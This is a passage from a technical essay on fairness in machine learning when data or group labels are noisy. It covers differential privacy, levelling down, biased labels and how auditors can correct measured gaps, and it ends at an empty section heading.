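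On real data, the effects were mostly small. Chernoff information has no general formula, so Nichani and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it. On Adult, the census dataset, they used six numerical features and compared men with women. The Chernoff difference and the accuracy curves stayed roughly flat as they added noise. On a survey of US high school students, they predicted who would score in the top half in mathematics. The Chernoff difference between white or Asian students and students from underrepresented minorities was larger, rose slightly with noise and then began to fall.

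The clearest narrowing came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 3s and 4s as one "group" and 7s and 9s as the other. Noise steadily reduced the Chernoff difference, and the first two accuracy curves overlapped within the variation between runs. This is weak evidence of a benefit, and the data don't involve people. The estimator also becomes unreliable above about 30 features, so it is unclear which of the three cases is most common in larger datasets.

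Adjusting thresholds for each group can also work poorly when the data is noisy. In *How Robust is your Fair Model?*, Small, Shao and colleagues (2022) compared three fairness corrections on five datasets while increasing the noise. The method from Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts thresholds for each group, often did best with weak noise and worst with strong noise. The other two became fairer as noise increased. One removes correlations between the features and the protected attribute before training, and the other builds a fairness requirement into training. Small and colleagues argue that a robust method should become fairer in this way, because strong noise makes the groups indistinguishable. But such noise also hides who is qualified, so a classifier can be robust in this sense and still be useless.

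### Noise added during training

An organisation can also leave its data intact and add noise to the training process, which gives central differential privacy. Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small batch of examples, calculates how to change the model to reduce its error on each one (the gradient), and adjusts the model slightly in the average direction. The private version clips each gradient to a maximum size to limit each person's influence, then adds random noise to the total.

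Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that differentially private training can reduce accuracy much more for small groups than for large ones. In one experiment, they cut the number of 8s in MNIST's training data from 5,851 to 500. Ordinary training recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With private training at an epsilon of 6.23, the figures were 77% and 98%. Clipping alone or noise alone left accuracy on 8s at 93%, so most of the loss came from combining the two. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. These produced large gradients, which clipping reduced to roughly the size of the noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar patterns for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English, which they had also made rare in the training data.

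The damage should shrink as the dataset grows. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022) prove in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* that private training can change common fairness measures by at most an amount roughly proportional to $\sqrt{p}/n$, where $p$ is the number of model parameters and $n$ the number of training records. For linear classifiers at an epsilon of 1, they calculated that their measure of unequal opportunity could change by at most 10.4 points, with 99% probability, with 182,339 photographs of celebrities. With 1.5 million US census records, the limit was 0.17 points.

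This doesn't contradict Khani and Liang, who find that errors remain unequal even with unlimited data. They add noise to each person's record, and its variance stays the same however many people there are. Mangold and colleagues add noise to the finished model or to the steps of its training, and a larger dataset needs less of it because each person has less influence on the result. Their guarantee covers only a class of well-behaved training problems that excludes most neural networks, and it compares the private model only with the non-private one, which may itself be very unfair. The guarantee is also weaker for models that make many decisions with low confidence, since a small change can reverse those decisions.

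For neural networks, the results vary by dataset and by measure. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested private training on six datasets at an epsilon of 5. When they kept the learning rate, batch size and other settings that worked best for ordinary training, the accuracy gap widened significantly on four of the six. The demographic parity gap widened on two of the five datasets where it applied, and the equalized odds gap on three.

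Demelius and colleagues tested a suggestion by de Oliveira and colleagues that the harm mostly disappears if developers choose training settings specifically for private training. Doing so improved accuracy on all six datasets but reduced the accuracy gap between groups on only three. It fully undid the widening caused by private training on only one, COMPAS. Choosing settings by trial and error also reveals some information about the training data, which uses up part of the privacy protection. Demelius and colleagues still recommend it, because settings borrowed from ordinary training gave more erratic results.

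Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, offer a theory of which groups lose most. For a small neural network, they derive an upper limit on the error for each group. The part of it that comes from privacy noise is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{noise level}}{\text{group's share of the data} \times \text{strength of its features} \times \text{clipping factor}}$$

The clipping factor is smaller for groups whose examples produce larger gradients. A group can do badly because it is rare, its distinguishing features are faint, or clipping removes more of what the model could learn from it. In experiments on artificial data, the gaps between groups widened as the noise increased. Individual examples can be at a disadvantage for the same reasons. The digits that a privately trained network misread were more often badly written.

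Developers often try to limit the damage from noise by first training a model on public data without it, then using private data only for the final stage. Xu and Chen show that this works less well when the two kinds of data differ. They trained a network on photographs of objects and animals, then continued training it privately on rotated ones. Accuracy was 91% without rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. This suggests that public data would help least with groups who look unlike the people in it, although the experiment measured only overall accuracy.

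## When acceptance rates converge and outcomes do not

If an auditor who knows everyone's true group confirms that noise has narrowed the demographic parity gap, the bank's decisions have really changed. But people may not be treated better, because noise can bring acceptance rates closer together by causing the bank to refuse people who would repay and lend to people who will default.

### Who gains and who loses in the credit score example

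In the earlier credit score example, where group 2's average was one point higher than group 1's and the bank accepted everyone above 0.5, noise with a variance of 3 cut the gap in acceptance rates from 38 points to 20. Now call an applicant qualified if their score before the noise is above 0.5. By this definition, the bank made no mistakes until it added the noise. These are the results for 1,000 applicants in each group, rounded to whole people:

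| | Group 1, before | Group 1, after | Group 2, before | Group 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 309 | 197 | 691 | 487 |
| Qualified, refused | 0 | 112 | 0 | 205 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 0 | 205 | 0 | 112 |
| Unqualified, refused | 691 | 487 | 309 | 197 |

Group 1's acceptance rate rises from 31% to 40%, but its qualified members do worse. The share of the group who are qualified and get loans falls from 30.9% to 19.7%, while the share who are unqualified and get loans rises from zero to 20.5%. About half of group 1's loans now go to people who will default, which harms them as well as the bank.

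Accuracy falls from 100% to 68% in both groups. The true positive rate falls from 100% in both to 64% in group 1 and 70% in group 2, so the noise creates an equal opportunity gap where there was none. The same calculation at other noise levels gives:

| Noise variance | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy | True positive rate, group 1 | True positive rate, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
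| 1 | 28 points | 77% | 71% | 79% |
| 3 | 20 points | 68% | 64% | 70% |
| 15 | 10 points | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Infinite | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The demographic parity gap shrinks at every step, while the equal opportunity gap opens and then closes. Both are zero only in the last row, where the bank in effect tosses a coin for each applicant.

The example starts from a perfect classifier, so noise could only raise its error rates. A real classifier may already have unequal error rates, and noise can then narrow both gaps, as it did for equalized odds in some FairNVT experiments.

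### Why equal acceptance rates require errors

Demographic parity makes some errors unavoidable when base rates differ. If the bank accepts 50% of each group, at least 19% of a group in which 31% are qualified must be unqualified people who get loans, and at least 19% of a group in which 69% are qualified must be qualified people who are turned down. A group's error rate is always at least the difference between its acceptance rate and its base rate.

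From this, Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that any classifier with equal acceptance rates satisfies

$$e_1 + e_2 \ge |b_1 - b_2|$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the groups' error rates and $b_1$ and $b_2$ their base rates. If a demographic parity gap remains, it reduces the minimum by the same amount:

$$e_1 + e_2 \ge |b_1 - b_2| - \text{demographic parity gap}$$

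When acceptance rates are exactly equal, at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates. High overall accuracy can hide this error. Suppose group 2 is a tenth of the applicants and has a base rate of 40%, against 60% in group 1. The bank can reach parity by making no errors in group 1 and accepting 60% of group 2. The bank's error rate is then 20% in group 2 but only 2% overall.

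In the credit score example, the base rates differ by 38 points and noise leaves a gap of 20 between the acceptance rates, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 19 points (the figures are rounded). With noise they add up to 63. The bank could have reached the same acceptance rates without noise by setting the threshold at 0.25 for group 1 and 0.75 for group 2. The error rate would then be 9% in each group instead of 32%, and loans would go to every qualified member of group 1 and 87% of the qualified members of group 2. Separate thresholds require the bank to use the protected attribute in its decisions, which the law often forbids. But the comparison shows that most of the mistakes in the example come from the noise, not from narrowing the gap in acceptance rates.

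Demographic parity is also easy to satisfy with a useless classifier. A bank that ignores its data and accepts each applicant with 50% probability has equal acceptance rates, and so does one that accepts everybody or nobody. Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, gave their classifier an extra input, which could be a random number. They reasoned that if the label and the protected attribute are highly correlated, a classifier can satisfy parity only by deciding at random. In their experiments, the extra input received more weight as that correlation grew. In the extreme case where everyone in one group is qualified and nobody in the other is, the two groups' error rates add up to 100% for any classifier with equal acceptance rates, so none has a lower average error across the groups than a coin toss.

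Random decisions satisfy equalized odds too, since everyone has the same chance whether qualified or not. For a useful classifier, the two standards conflict. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), then

$$\text{demographic parity gap} = |b_1 - b_2| \times |\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}|$$

When base rates differ, this is zero only if qualified and unqualified people are equally likely to be accepted.

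### Removing group information without adding noise

Parikh and colleagues studied this conflict in real data. They trained 1,800 models on five datasets of personal or community records, and another 60 on chest X-rays. The main method for the records, Fair Normalizing Flows, uses a neural network to convert the features into new ones with nearly the same distribution in both groups. It removes information about the group without adding noise.

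Besides the natural data, they made a version with equal base rates and versions with half or three-quarters of the positive examples removed from the group that had fewer. The table shows the results with half removed, averaged over three runs. The ranking score is the chance that a model scores a random person with a positive label above a random person without one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The last three columns list ordinary training first and the model without group information second.

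| Dataset and groups | Positive labels in each group | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women and men | 6%, 31% | 40, 4 | 28, 40 | 89%, 79% |
| Dutch census, women and men | 20%, 62% | 30, 1 | 5, 31 | 90%, 71% |
| US communities, fewer and more Black residents | 15%, 69% | 43, 5 | 20, 28 | 85%, 67% |
| Taiwan credit, women and men | 12%, 25% | 7, 1 | 8, 14 | 75%, 68% |
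| COMPAS, white and Black defendants | 24%, 54% | 21, 2 | 15, 11 | 71%, 64% |

The most striking result is the Dutch one, where the task was to predict who had a high-level occupation. Ordinary training produced similar error rates for women and men. Removing group information almost eliminated the difference in positive predictions but created an equalized odds gap of 31 points. Because far more men than women have positive labels, the model can equalize positive prediction rates only by giving positive predictions to many women without such jobs or denying them to many men who have them.

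The method still left an equalized odds gap of 27 points in the natural Dutch data, where 33% of women and 63% of men had positive labels, so the widened base rates aren't the only reason. Like the noise in the credit score example, the method caused far more errors than parity required. The two groups' error rates added up to 70 points, while the minimum under the bound was about 30.

The equalized odds gap did fall on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, from 10 points to 5 for fluid in the lungs and from 9 to 5 for an enlarged heart. The ordinary X-ray models contained much more information about patients' sex than the diagnosis required, so removing that information may have stopped them from using sex as a shortcut.

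The results also depend on the threshold for a positive prediction. For the table, Parikh and colleagues chose thresholds that best separated positive from negative cases. At the common default of 0.5, the equalized odds gap on Adult fell from 39 points to 6 because the model made few positive predictions for anyone. This is close to the case in which strong noise on the protected attribute leads a model to reject everyone. On the Dutch data, the gap still rose at 0.5, from 6 points to 22. Parikh and colleagues say the result for US communities also holds at both thresholds, but in their figures the gap at 0.5 fell from 27 points to 19.

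They also tried matching the two groups' features separately for people with positive labels and people with negative labels. On Adult, this reduced the equalized odds gap from 28 points to 8 and the demographic parity gap from 40 to 17, while the ranking score fell by only three points. On the Dutch data, it left a demographic parity gap of 27 points, most of which reflected the difference in base rates.

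The bound and the conflict with equalized odds hold for every classifier, so they apply to noise too, but the effects may differ in size. Fair Normalizing Flows specifically targets differences between the groups, while ordinary feature noise blurs all differences, including those between qualified and unqualified people within each group. So Parikh and colleagues show that a very small demographic parity gap can coexist with much more unequal errors, but not how often noise produces that combination.

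### The objection to levelling down

In the credit score example, qualified people did worse in both groups. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that researchers accept results like this too easily because they measure fairness only by the gap between groups. The gap alone doesn't show whether one group gained or the other lost.

Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its operators can lower the threshold for Black patients, which finds more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the operators can still close it by reclassifying some high-risk white patients as low-risk. This leaves more white patients with undiagnosed cancer and doesn't help any Black patients.

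Levelling down often achieves equality with the smallest loss of accuracy. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates but doesn't specify the rate, so developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing the decisions that a model is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, which usually means accepting some borderline people from the worse-off group and refusing some from the better-off one. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and both narrowed the gap by raising the worse-off group's acceptance rate and lowering the better-off group's.

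Noise is a cruder method, because it can also lead to the refusal of applicants far above the threshold.

The objection has a long history in philosophy. Someone who values only equality must see an improvement in at least one respect when everyone becomes equally badly off. Most egalitarians avoid this conclusion by valuing people's welfare as well. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that levelling down can be insulting. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents then had equal access, but the city had shown contempt for the people who had asked to be let in. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

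They allow two exceptions. Taking something from the better-off group can be justified if the good is scarce and that group's share rests on an unfair advantage, as with funding for men's college sports. It can also serve as a temporary protest, as when Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's ban on same-sex marriage was in dispute. Neither exception does much to justify noise. Even when a bank can make only a fixed number of loans, noise causes some of them to go to less qualified people within each group.

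Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum that every group must reach, such as a minimum acceptance rate or true positive rate. On the Adult dataset, they raised women's rate of positive predictions to men's without lowering men's. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. Raising women's rate only to the level they would have had under ordinary parity reduced accuracy less.

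In the credit score example, noise raised group 1's acceptance rate to 40%. The bank could reach the same rate without noise by lowering group 1's threshold to 0.25 and leaving group 2's at 0.5. The 93 extra loans per 1,000 members of group 1 would all go to people just below the qualification standard. The demographic parity gap would be 29 points, larger than with noise, but the bank would not refuse any qualified person in either group.

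### When the labels record past discrimination

All these error rates are valid only if the labels are correct. If the labels record past discrimination, a classifier can look inaccurate because it treats people better than earlier decision-makers did.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 people in each group would repay, but loan officers wrongly recorded 200 of the 600 in group 2 as unqualified. The recorded base rates are then 60% and 40%. A bank that accepts exactly the people who would repay satisfies demographic parity and makes no mistakes. But measured against the records, its error rate in group 2 is 20% and its false positive rate there is 33%, while both are zero in group 1. A classifier that copies the officers would have perfect accuracy and a zero equalized odds gap by the same measure, but it would refuse a third of the qualified people in group 2. The base-rate bound still holds for the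 recorded labels, but the "errors" it requires here are correct decisions.

*Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) turns this into a formal argument about which measure to use. It builds on a distinction from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) between what a decision-maker wants to know and what the data records. A court may want to know who will commit another crime, but its data records who was arrested again. Yeom and Tschantz object when the gap in a model's acceptance rates between groups is larger than the groups' real difference in the quality that matters. If the groups don't differ in that quality, any gap is too large, which supports demographic parity. If the recorded labels are accurate, equalized odds is enough, because by the formula above the gap is then no larger than the difference in base rates. Yeom and Tschantz think neither assumption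 is likely to be exactly true, and they propose a test that can be adjusted to the amount of bias in the data.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who raised the levelling-down objection, are also concerned about biased records. Their paper *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* recommends "bias transforming" measures for meeting the aims of EU equality law, instead of measures that take existing inequalities as given. This is compatible with their objection to levelling down, since a bank can raise the acceptance rate of a group that its records undervalue without lowering anyone else's.

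Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers in US credit score data. Even at fairly low levels of this bias, the lending rule that maximized profit on the altered data without a fairness constraint refused every Black applicant. Requiring either demographic parity or equal true positive rates prevented this.

They also proved that a classifier that meets either requirement on such data also meets it on the correct labels. Demographic parity carries over because its formula contains no labels. Equal opportunity carries over because the mislabelling is random among group 2's qualified people, so those who keep the correct label are representative of all of them. In the example with 600 qualified people in each group, the perfect bank has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups even according to the faulty records.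 Equal false positive rates on the faulty data, however, do not guarantee equal rates on the correct labels. Under all three requirements, the bank sets higher thresholds for both groups than it would with correct labels, so fewer people get loans.

Equal opportunity is another possible response to biased labels. Blum and Stangl, in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), find that training with an equal opportunity requirement can recover the best classifier from labels with this kind of bias, while demographic parity and equalized odds are inadequate. Their standard is stricter than the one Liao and Naghizadeh use, which is only that the fairness requirement still holds on correct data. But Liao and Naghizadeh show that if past officials wrongly recorded unqualified members of the favoured group as qualified, demographic parity still holds on correct data and equal opportunity generally doesn't.

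Even where parity is the right goal, noise may be a poor way to reach it. Suppose discrimination lowered every score in group 1 by one point, and the two groups' scores would otherwise have been identical. Then 691 of every 1,000 people in each group are really qualified, but without noise the bank accepts all 691 in group 2 and only 309 in group 1. With a noise variance of 3, it accepts 487 of the qualified people in group 2 and 345 in group 1. The true equal opportunity gap falls from 55 points to 21, but only 36 more qualified people in group 1 get loans, while 205 in group 2 lose theirs. If the bank instead added the missing point to group 1's scores, all 691 qualified people in each group would get loans.

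### What evidence would decide a particular case

The simplest evidence is a table like the first one in this section, which would immediately reveal levelling down by showing how many qualified and unqualified people are accepted in each group before and after adding noise. How harmful the changes are depends on the decision. A missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary scan, while an unaffordable loan can harm the borrower.

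Such a table is only as reliable as its labels, so it matters how the organisation obtained them. A record that someone repaid a loan is better evidence than a loan officer's opinion that they would not, although even repayment can reflect discrimination if one group had to pay higher interest. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), by some of the same researchers as the Parikh study, shows how misleading bad labels can be. The researchers trained models to mark out regions of images and deliberately corrupted one group's labels. On celebrity photographs, raising the corruption level from 50% to 75% reduced the performance gap measured with the corrupted labels from 11.4 points to 10.0, but increased the gap measured with the correct labels from 5.5 points to 17.0.

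An investigator without correct labels can still check whether biased labels could plausibly explain different base rates. *How to be fair?* (2024) derives a condition that a dataset should meet if it came from a population with equal base rates and its labels were then altered. One of the paper's two example datasets was unlikely to have arisen that way, but the other could have. Meeting the condition shows only that biased labels are a possible explanation.

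Another approach is to calculate how much label bias would overturn a result. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell calculate how many white defendants in the COMPAS data must have reoffended without being caught for the measured differences from Black defendants to disappear. That number depends on the measure used, such as the false positive rate or the false negative rate. If independent evidence, such as surveys of crime victims, suggested less hidden reoffending than that, biased labels could not explain the whole difference.

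Sometimes no such evidence exists. *An Algorithm for Removing Sensitive Information* holds that, without a reliable benchmark for biased arrest data, it is most reasonable to assume that average criminality doesn't depend on race. This assumption supports demographic parity, but it rests on a judgement about where the burden of proof should lie, and people who trust arrest records more will reject it.

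Lenders also never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the equal opportunity gap among accepted people is always zero, since every qualified person in that sample has been accepted. A bank can estimate the missing outcomes with a model, but the model's errors then distort the result. It could get more direct evidence by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and recording how many in each group repay.

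## Whether the true gap can be recovered from noisy data

An auditor who knows how much noise a program added to the group column can estimate the true gap without learning anyone's true group. In the bank example, randomized response at epsilon = 1 has an attenuation factor of 0.462, so it shrinks a true gap of 20 points to a measured 9.2. The auditor divides 9.2 by 0.462 and gets 20, apart from rounding.

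The division also magnifies chance errors. Suppose 10,000 people apply, half from each group. With the true column, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its chance error) is about 1.0 point. The measured gap has nearly the same standard error, but dividing by 0.462 raises it to 2.2 points. The last column shows how many applicants the auditor would need for the precision that 10,000 true records give:

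| Epsilon | Attenuation factor | Standard error after correction | Applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 1.0 points | 10,000 |
| 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.0 points | 10,500 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.3 points | 17,500 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.2 points | 48,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 4.1 points | 173,000 |

The correction can't make an inconclusive audit conclusive. When group 2 made up only 200 of 2,000 applicants, the auditor measured a gap of 3.9 points with a margin of error of 4.7. Dividing both by the attenuation factor of 0.19 gives a gap of about 20 points with a margin of about 24, so the range still includes zero.

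At epsilon = 1, 10,000 randomized answers give an auditor about as much information as 2,100 true ones. The auditor would learn roughly as much if a random fifth of the applicants revealed their true group, but those people would lose their privacy protection. Mozannar and colleagues make the same comparison in general terms, treating the privacy level as setting an "effective number of samples".

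### Correcting for several groups

With more than two groups, the auditor first corrects the number of people in each group and then calculates the rates. Let $p$ be the probability of keeping the true group, $s$ the probability of recording any particular other group, $N$ the total number of applicants and $m_a$ the number on record in group $a$. On average, each recorded group contains a fraction $s$ of all applicants, plus an extra fraction $p-s$ of its real members. The estimated true size is therefore

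$$n_a = \frac{m_a - sN}{p - s}$$

Applied to accepted applicants alone, the same formula estimates how many people the bank accepted from each group. Here is an example with three groups at epsilon = 1, where $p$ is 57.6% and $s$ is 21.2%:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True applicants | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| True acceptance rate | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Applicants on record | 4,304 | 3,212 | 2,484 |
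| Accepted on record | 2,477 | 1,712 | 1,311 |
| Acceptance rate on record | 57.5% | 53.3% | 52.8% |

In the recorded data, groups 2 and 3 look almost the same. The formula corrects group 3's 2,484 recorded applicants to about 1,000 and its 1,311 recorded acceptances to about 400, which gives the true rate of 40%. These figures are averages, and in a real audit of this size the corrected rate for group 3 would have a standard error of about six percentage points. For a very small group, the formula can produce a negative number of people.

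If the error probabilities differ between groups, the auditor arranges them in a matrix and multiplies the recorded counts by its inverse. Mozannar and colleagues use matrix inversion to estimate violations of equalized odds, with separate calculations for people with positive and negative labels. They also prove a limit on the estimate's error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is no larger than

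$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(16/\delta)}{2n}} \; \frac{4C^2}{m^2}, \qquad C = \frac{k-2+e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of records, $k$ the number of groups and $m$ the share of the data in the smallest combination of group and label, such as qualified members of a minority. $C$ is the price of privacy. At epsilon = 1 it is 1.6 for two groups and 3.9 for six. Because the required number of records grows with the fourth power of $C$, going from two groups to six multiplies it by about 37, even before allowing for the smaller groups.

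The limit is too loose for planning an audit. For 10,000 records at epsilon = 1, split into two groups of equal size with half of each qualified, it allows an error of more than 100 points. By this limit, guaranteeing an error below 5 points with 95% probability would take about 30 million records. A direct calculation for those 10,000 records gives the equal opportunity gap a standard error of only about 3 points.

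### Using the correction in training

Lamy and colleagues prove that the true gap is within a tolerance $\tau$ exactly when the measured gap is within $\tau$ times the attenuation factor, so an organisation that trains a classifier with noisy groups has to tighten its tolerance by that factor. To keep the true gap below 5 points at epsilon = 1 with equal groups, the bank would train its classifier to a measured gap below 2.3 points. The method works with any training program that accepts such a tolerance, and it does not require guessing any individual's true group.

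When the noise level is unknown, Lamy and colleagues estimate it from the noisy data using existing statistical methods. These methods need further assumptions, typically that some people's features identify their group with near certainty.

Mozannar and colleagues add a second step. They divide the training data in half and use the first half to train a classifier that has roughly equal error rates between the recorded groups and does not use the noisy column when it makes decisions. Its fairness guarantee is weaker for more complex types of model, because a flexible model can satisfy the requirement on the training data and violate it on new people.

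The second step uses the other half of the data to adjust the first classifier's decisions. The final classifier accepts each person with a probability that depends on the first classifier's decision and the person's recorded group. Given how often records are wrong, the program can calculate how any set of probabilities would affect the true groups. It then picks the most accurate set that brings those groups' estimated error rates close together.

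The bank earlier tried to close its gap by accepting a random 16.9% of the refused applicants recorded as group 2. This removed the measured gap but left a true gap of 14.4 points. To equalise the true acceptance rates, at 66.5%, the bank would have to accept 60.4% of those refused applicants instead. An audit using the same noisy column would then report a gap of 24 points in favour of group 2. Treatment within group 2 would also depend on chance, since 76% of members with a correct record would get a loan but only 40% of those with a wrong one.

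Mozannar and colleagues tried both steps on the 48,842 records of the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute. At every privacy level, the second step reduced violations of equalized odds but also reduced accuracy, though less so at higher epsilon. At low epsilon, the first step's fairness requirement had no effect because the recorded groups were so similar that a classifier could satisfy it without changing.

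### How corrected methods perform

The most direct test of a correction is to train on noisy group labels and measure the result with the true ones. Lamy and colleagues did this on COMPAS after randomly changing 15% of the race records, which corresponds to an epsilon of 1.73. The true demographic parity gap was close to the requested level with the tightened tolerance, and well above it without the tightening. A third method, which first tried to repair the race column, lost much more accuracy. These results are averages over only three runs, but they agree with the theory.

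*Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* extends the correction to several groups and to ratios, such as the one in the four-fifths rule. The method corrects the numerator and denominator of each group's rate separately, similar to the three-group calculation above, and uses the corrected rates in the training requirement. The paper's guarantee assumes that more than half of the records in each group are correct. Randomized response with six groups at epsilon = 1 doesn't meet this condition because it keeps only 35% of the true values.

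The paper tested the method on Adult, with 30% of one sex and 10% of the other on record incorrectly. The ratio below is the lower rate of positive predictions divided by the higher one:

| Method | Accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 80% | 0.31 |
| Requirement on the noisy column, uncorrected | 76% | 0.68 |
| Lamy and colleagues, loosest tolerance | 78% | 0.69 |
| Lamy and colleagues, strictest tolerance | 35% | 0.99 |
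| Corrected rates, target ratio of 0.9 | 76% | 0.85 |

These results are weak evidence for the corrected method, even though it looks best. The paper computed the ratios with the noisy column of the test data, so the true ratios would be lower. The ratios also varied widely between runs. Only 24% of people in this version of Adult have a high income, so a classifier that predicted a low income for everyone would also be 76% accurate.

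Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared 14 classifiers on four datasets. They randomly changed between 10% and 90% of the records of people's sex, repeated each test ten times and scored the results with the true sex. Their comparison leaves out the corrected-rates method, because its code did not support their fairness measure. It includes three methods designed for noisy groups:

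- The method of Mozannar and colleagues performed consistently well.
- A method that assigns people to groups by probability had poor accuracy on all four datasets and was often unstable.
- A method that guards against the worst plausible error in the groups also had poor accuracy on all four.

Two ordinary fairness methods did about as well as the best of these. One reweights the training examples, and the other is the training procedure that Mozannar and colleagues use in their first step. A method called ARL also did well on most datasets, although it never receives the protected attribute. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that complex noise-tolerant methods may not always be necessary.

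The experiment may have barely tested the corrections. Most of the fair classifiers came close to equalized odds even when half the records listed the wrong sex. At that error rate the sex column is random, so information about sex can't have produced the result. On two of the datasets, classifiers with no fairness requirement were also close. The score also averages the differences in true and false positive rates, so a 10-point difference in one rate cancels out an opposite 10-point difference in the other.

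The same puzzle appears in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* by Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025). They require the classifier to be fair for every set of groups within a certain distance of the recorded ones, rather than trying to undo the noise. The distance depends on the share of wrong records, so noisier data leads to a stricter requirement. They measure fairness with the same ranking score that Parikh and colleagues used, and define a "violation" as the largest difference between the overall score and the score for any pairing of groups.

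These are the violations on Adult, in percentage points:

| Method | 10% of records wrong | 50% of records wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary fairness method | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Wu and colleagues | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The new method has the smallest violations, and its ranking score at 50% noise is about 1.4 points below that of the model without a fairness requirement. With half the records wrong, the recorded groups again contain no information, yet both fairness methods still halve the violation. The ordinary method barely got worse as noise increased, so noise did little harm that a robust method could prevent. Wu and colleagues also tested their method on detecting faked videos, where it usually had the smallest violation. They scored those tests with inferred demographic groups, and nobody can check the true group of a computer-generated face.

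Noise can do more damage to other methods, as the earlier results for FairSplit show.

### Wrong assumptions about the noise

All these corrections depend on the noise probabilities. Suppose the auditor believes 15% of the bank's records are wrong, when 26.9% are. The auditor divides the measured gap of 9.2 points by 0.70 and reports 13.2 points instead of the true 20. If the auditor believes 35% are wrong, the estimate is 30.8 points. When noise is strong, the attenuation factor is close to zero, so a small mistake in the assumed error rate changes the estimate a lot.

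Lamy and colleagues tested their method on data about law students after changing 20% of one racial group's records and none of the other's. The results were still close to those from training on the true records, as long as the estimated error rate was reasonably accurate.

The auditor also needs a separate error rate for each group. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and 400 members of group 2 conceal their group and appear as group 1. The recorded acceptance rates are then 54.3% and 40%, a gap of 14.3 points. An auditor who knows only that 20% of all records are wrong might assume that the errors are symmetrical, divide the gap by 0.6 and report 23.8 points. With the correct error rate for each group, the auditor would divide by an attenuation factor of 0.71 and recover the true gap of 20 points.

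Randomized response avoids both problems, since the organisation chooses the probabilities and can publish them.

### When errors are related to the decision

Many US auditors have no record of people's race and estimate it from surnames and addresses. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on how common each surname is in each racial group with figures on where each group lives. It gives each person a probability of belonging to each group, such as a 70% chance of being white. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group, which Osoba and colleagues at LinkedIn consider unlikely.

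An auditor can assign everyone to their most likely group, or divide each person among the groups in proportion to the probabilities. Either method can fail badly. In the earlier example, 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 live in northern postcodes. If the groups are equal in size, someone in the north has a 70% chance of belonging to group 1. The table shows three banks with different acceptance rates. Positive gaps favour group 1.

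| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern members of group 1 | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Northern members of group 2 | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Southern members of group 1 | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| Southern members of group 2 | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| True gap | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Likeliest group | 8 | 40 | −12 |
| Likeliest group, divided by 0.4 | 20 | 100 | −30 |
| Weighted by probability | 3.2 | 16 | −4.8 |

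At bank A, decisions depend only on the applicant's group. Assigning people to their most likely group understates the gap, and dividing by the attenuation factor of 0.4 recovers the true gap. At bank B, from the earlier example, decisions depend only on the postcode, and the same assignment overstates the gap. Dividing by 0.4 then gives an absurd gap of 100 points, while weighting by probability gives the correct one. At bank C, both methods reverse the gap, so the bank appears to favour group 2.

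The error at each bank comes from people whose postcode puts them in the wrong group. Bank C treats southern members of group 1 very well and northern members of group 2 very badly, so swapping their groups reverses the result.

Mozannar and colleagues prove that, for equalized odds, weighting by probability recovers the true gap in large samples if the probabilities account for the person's label and all the features the classifier can use. Probabilities based only on surname and address do not meet this condition, because income may differ by race within a neighbourhood and a lender's decisions depend on income.

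### Bounds on the true gap

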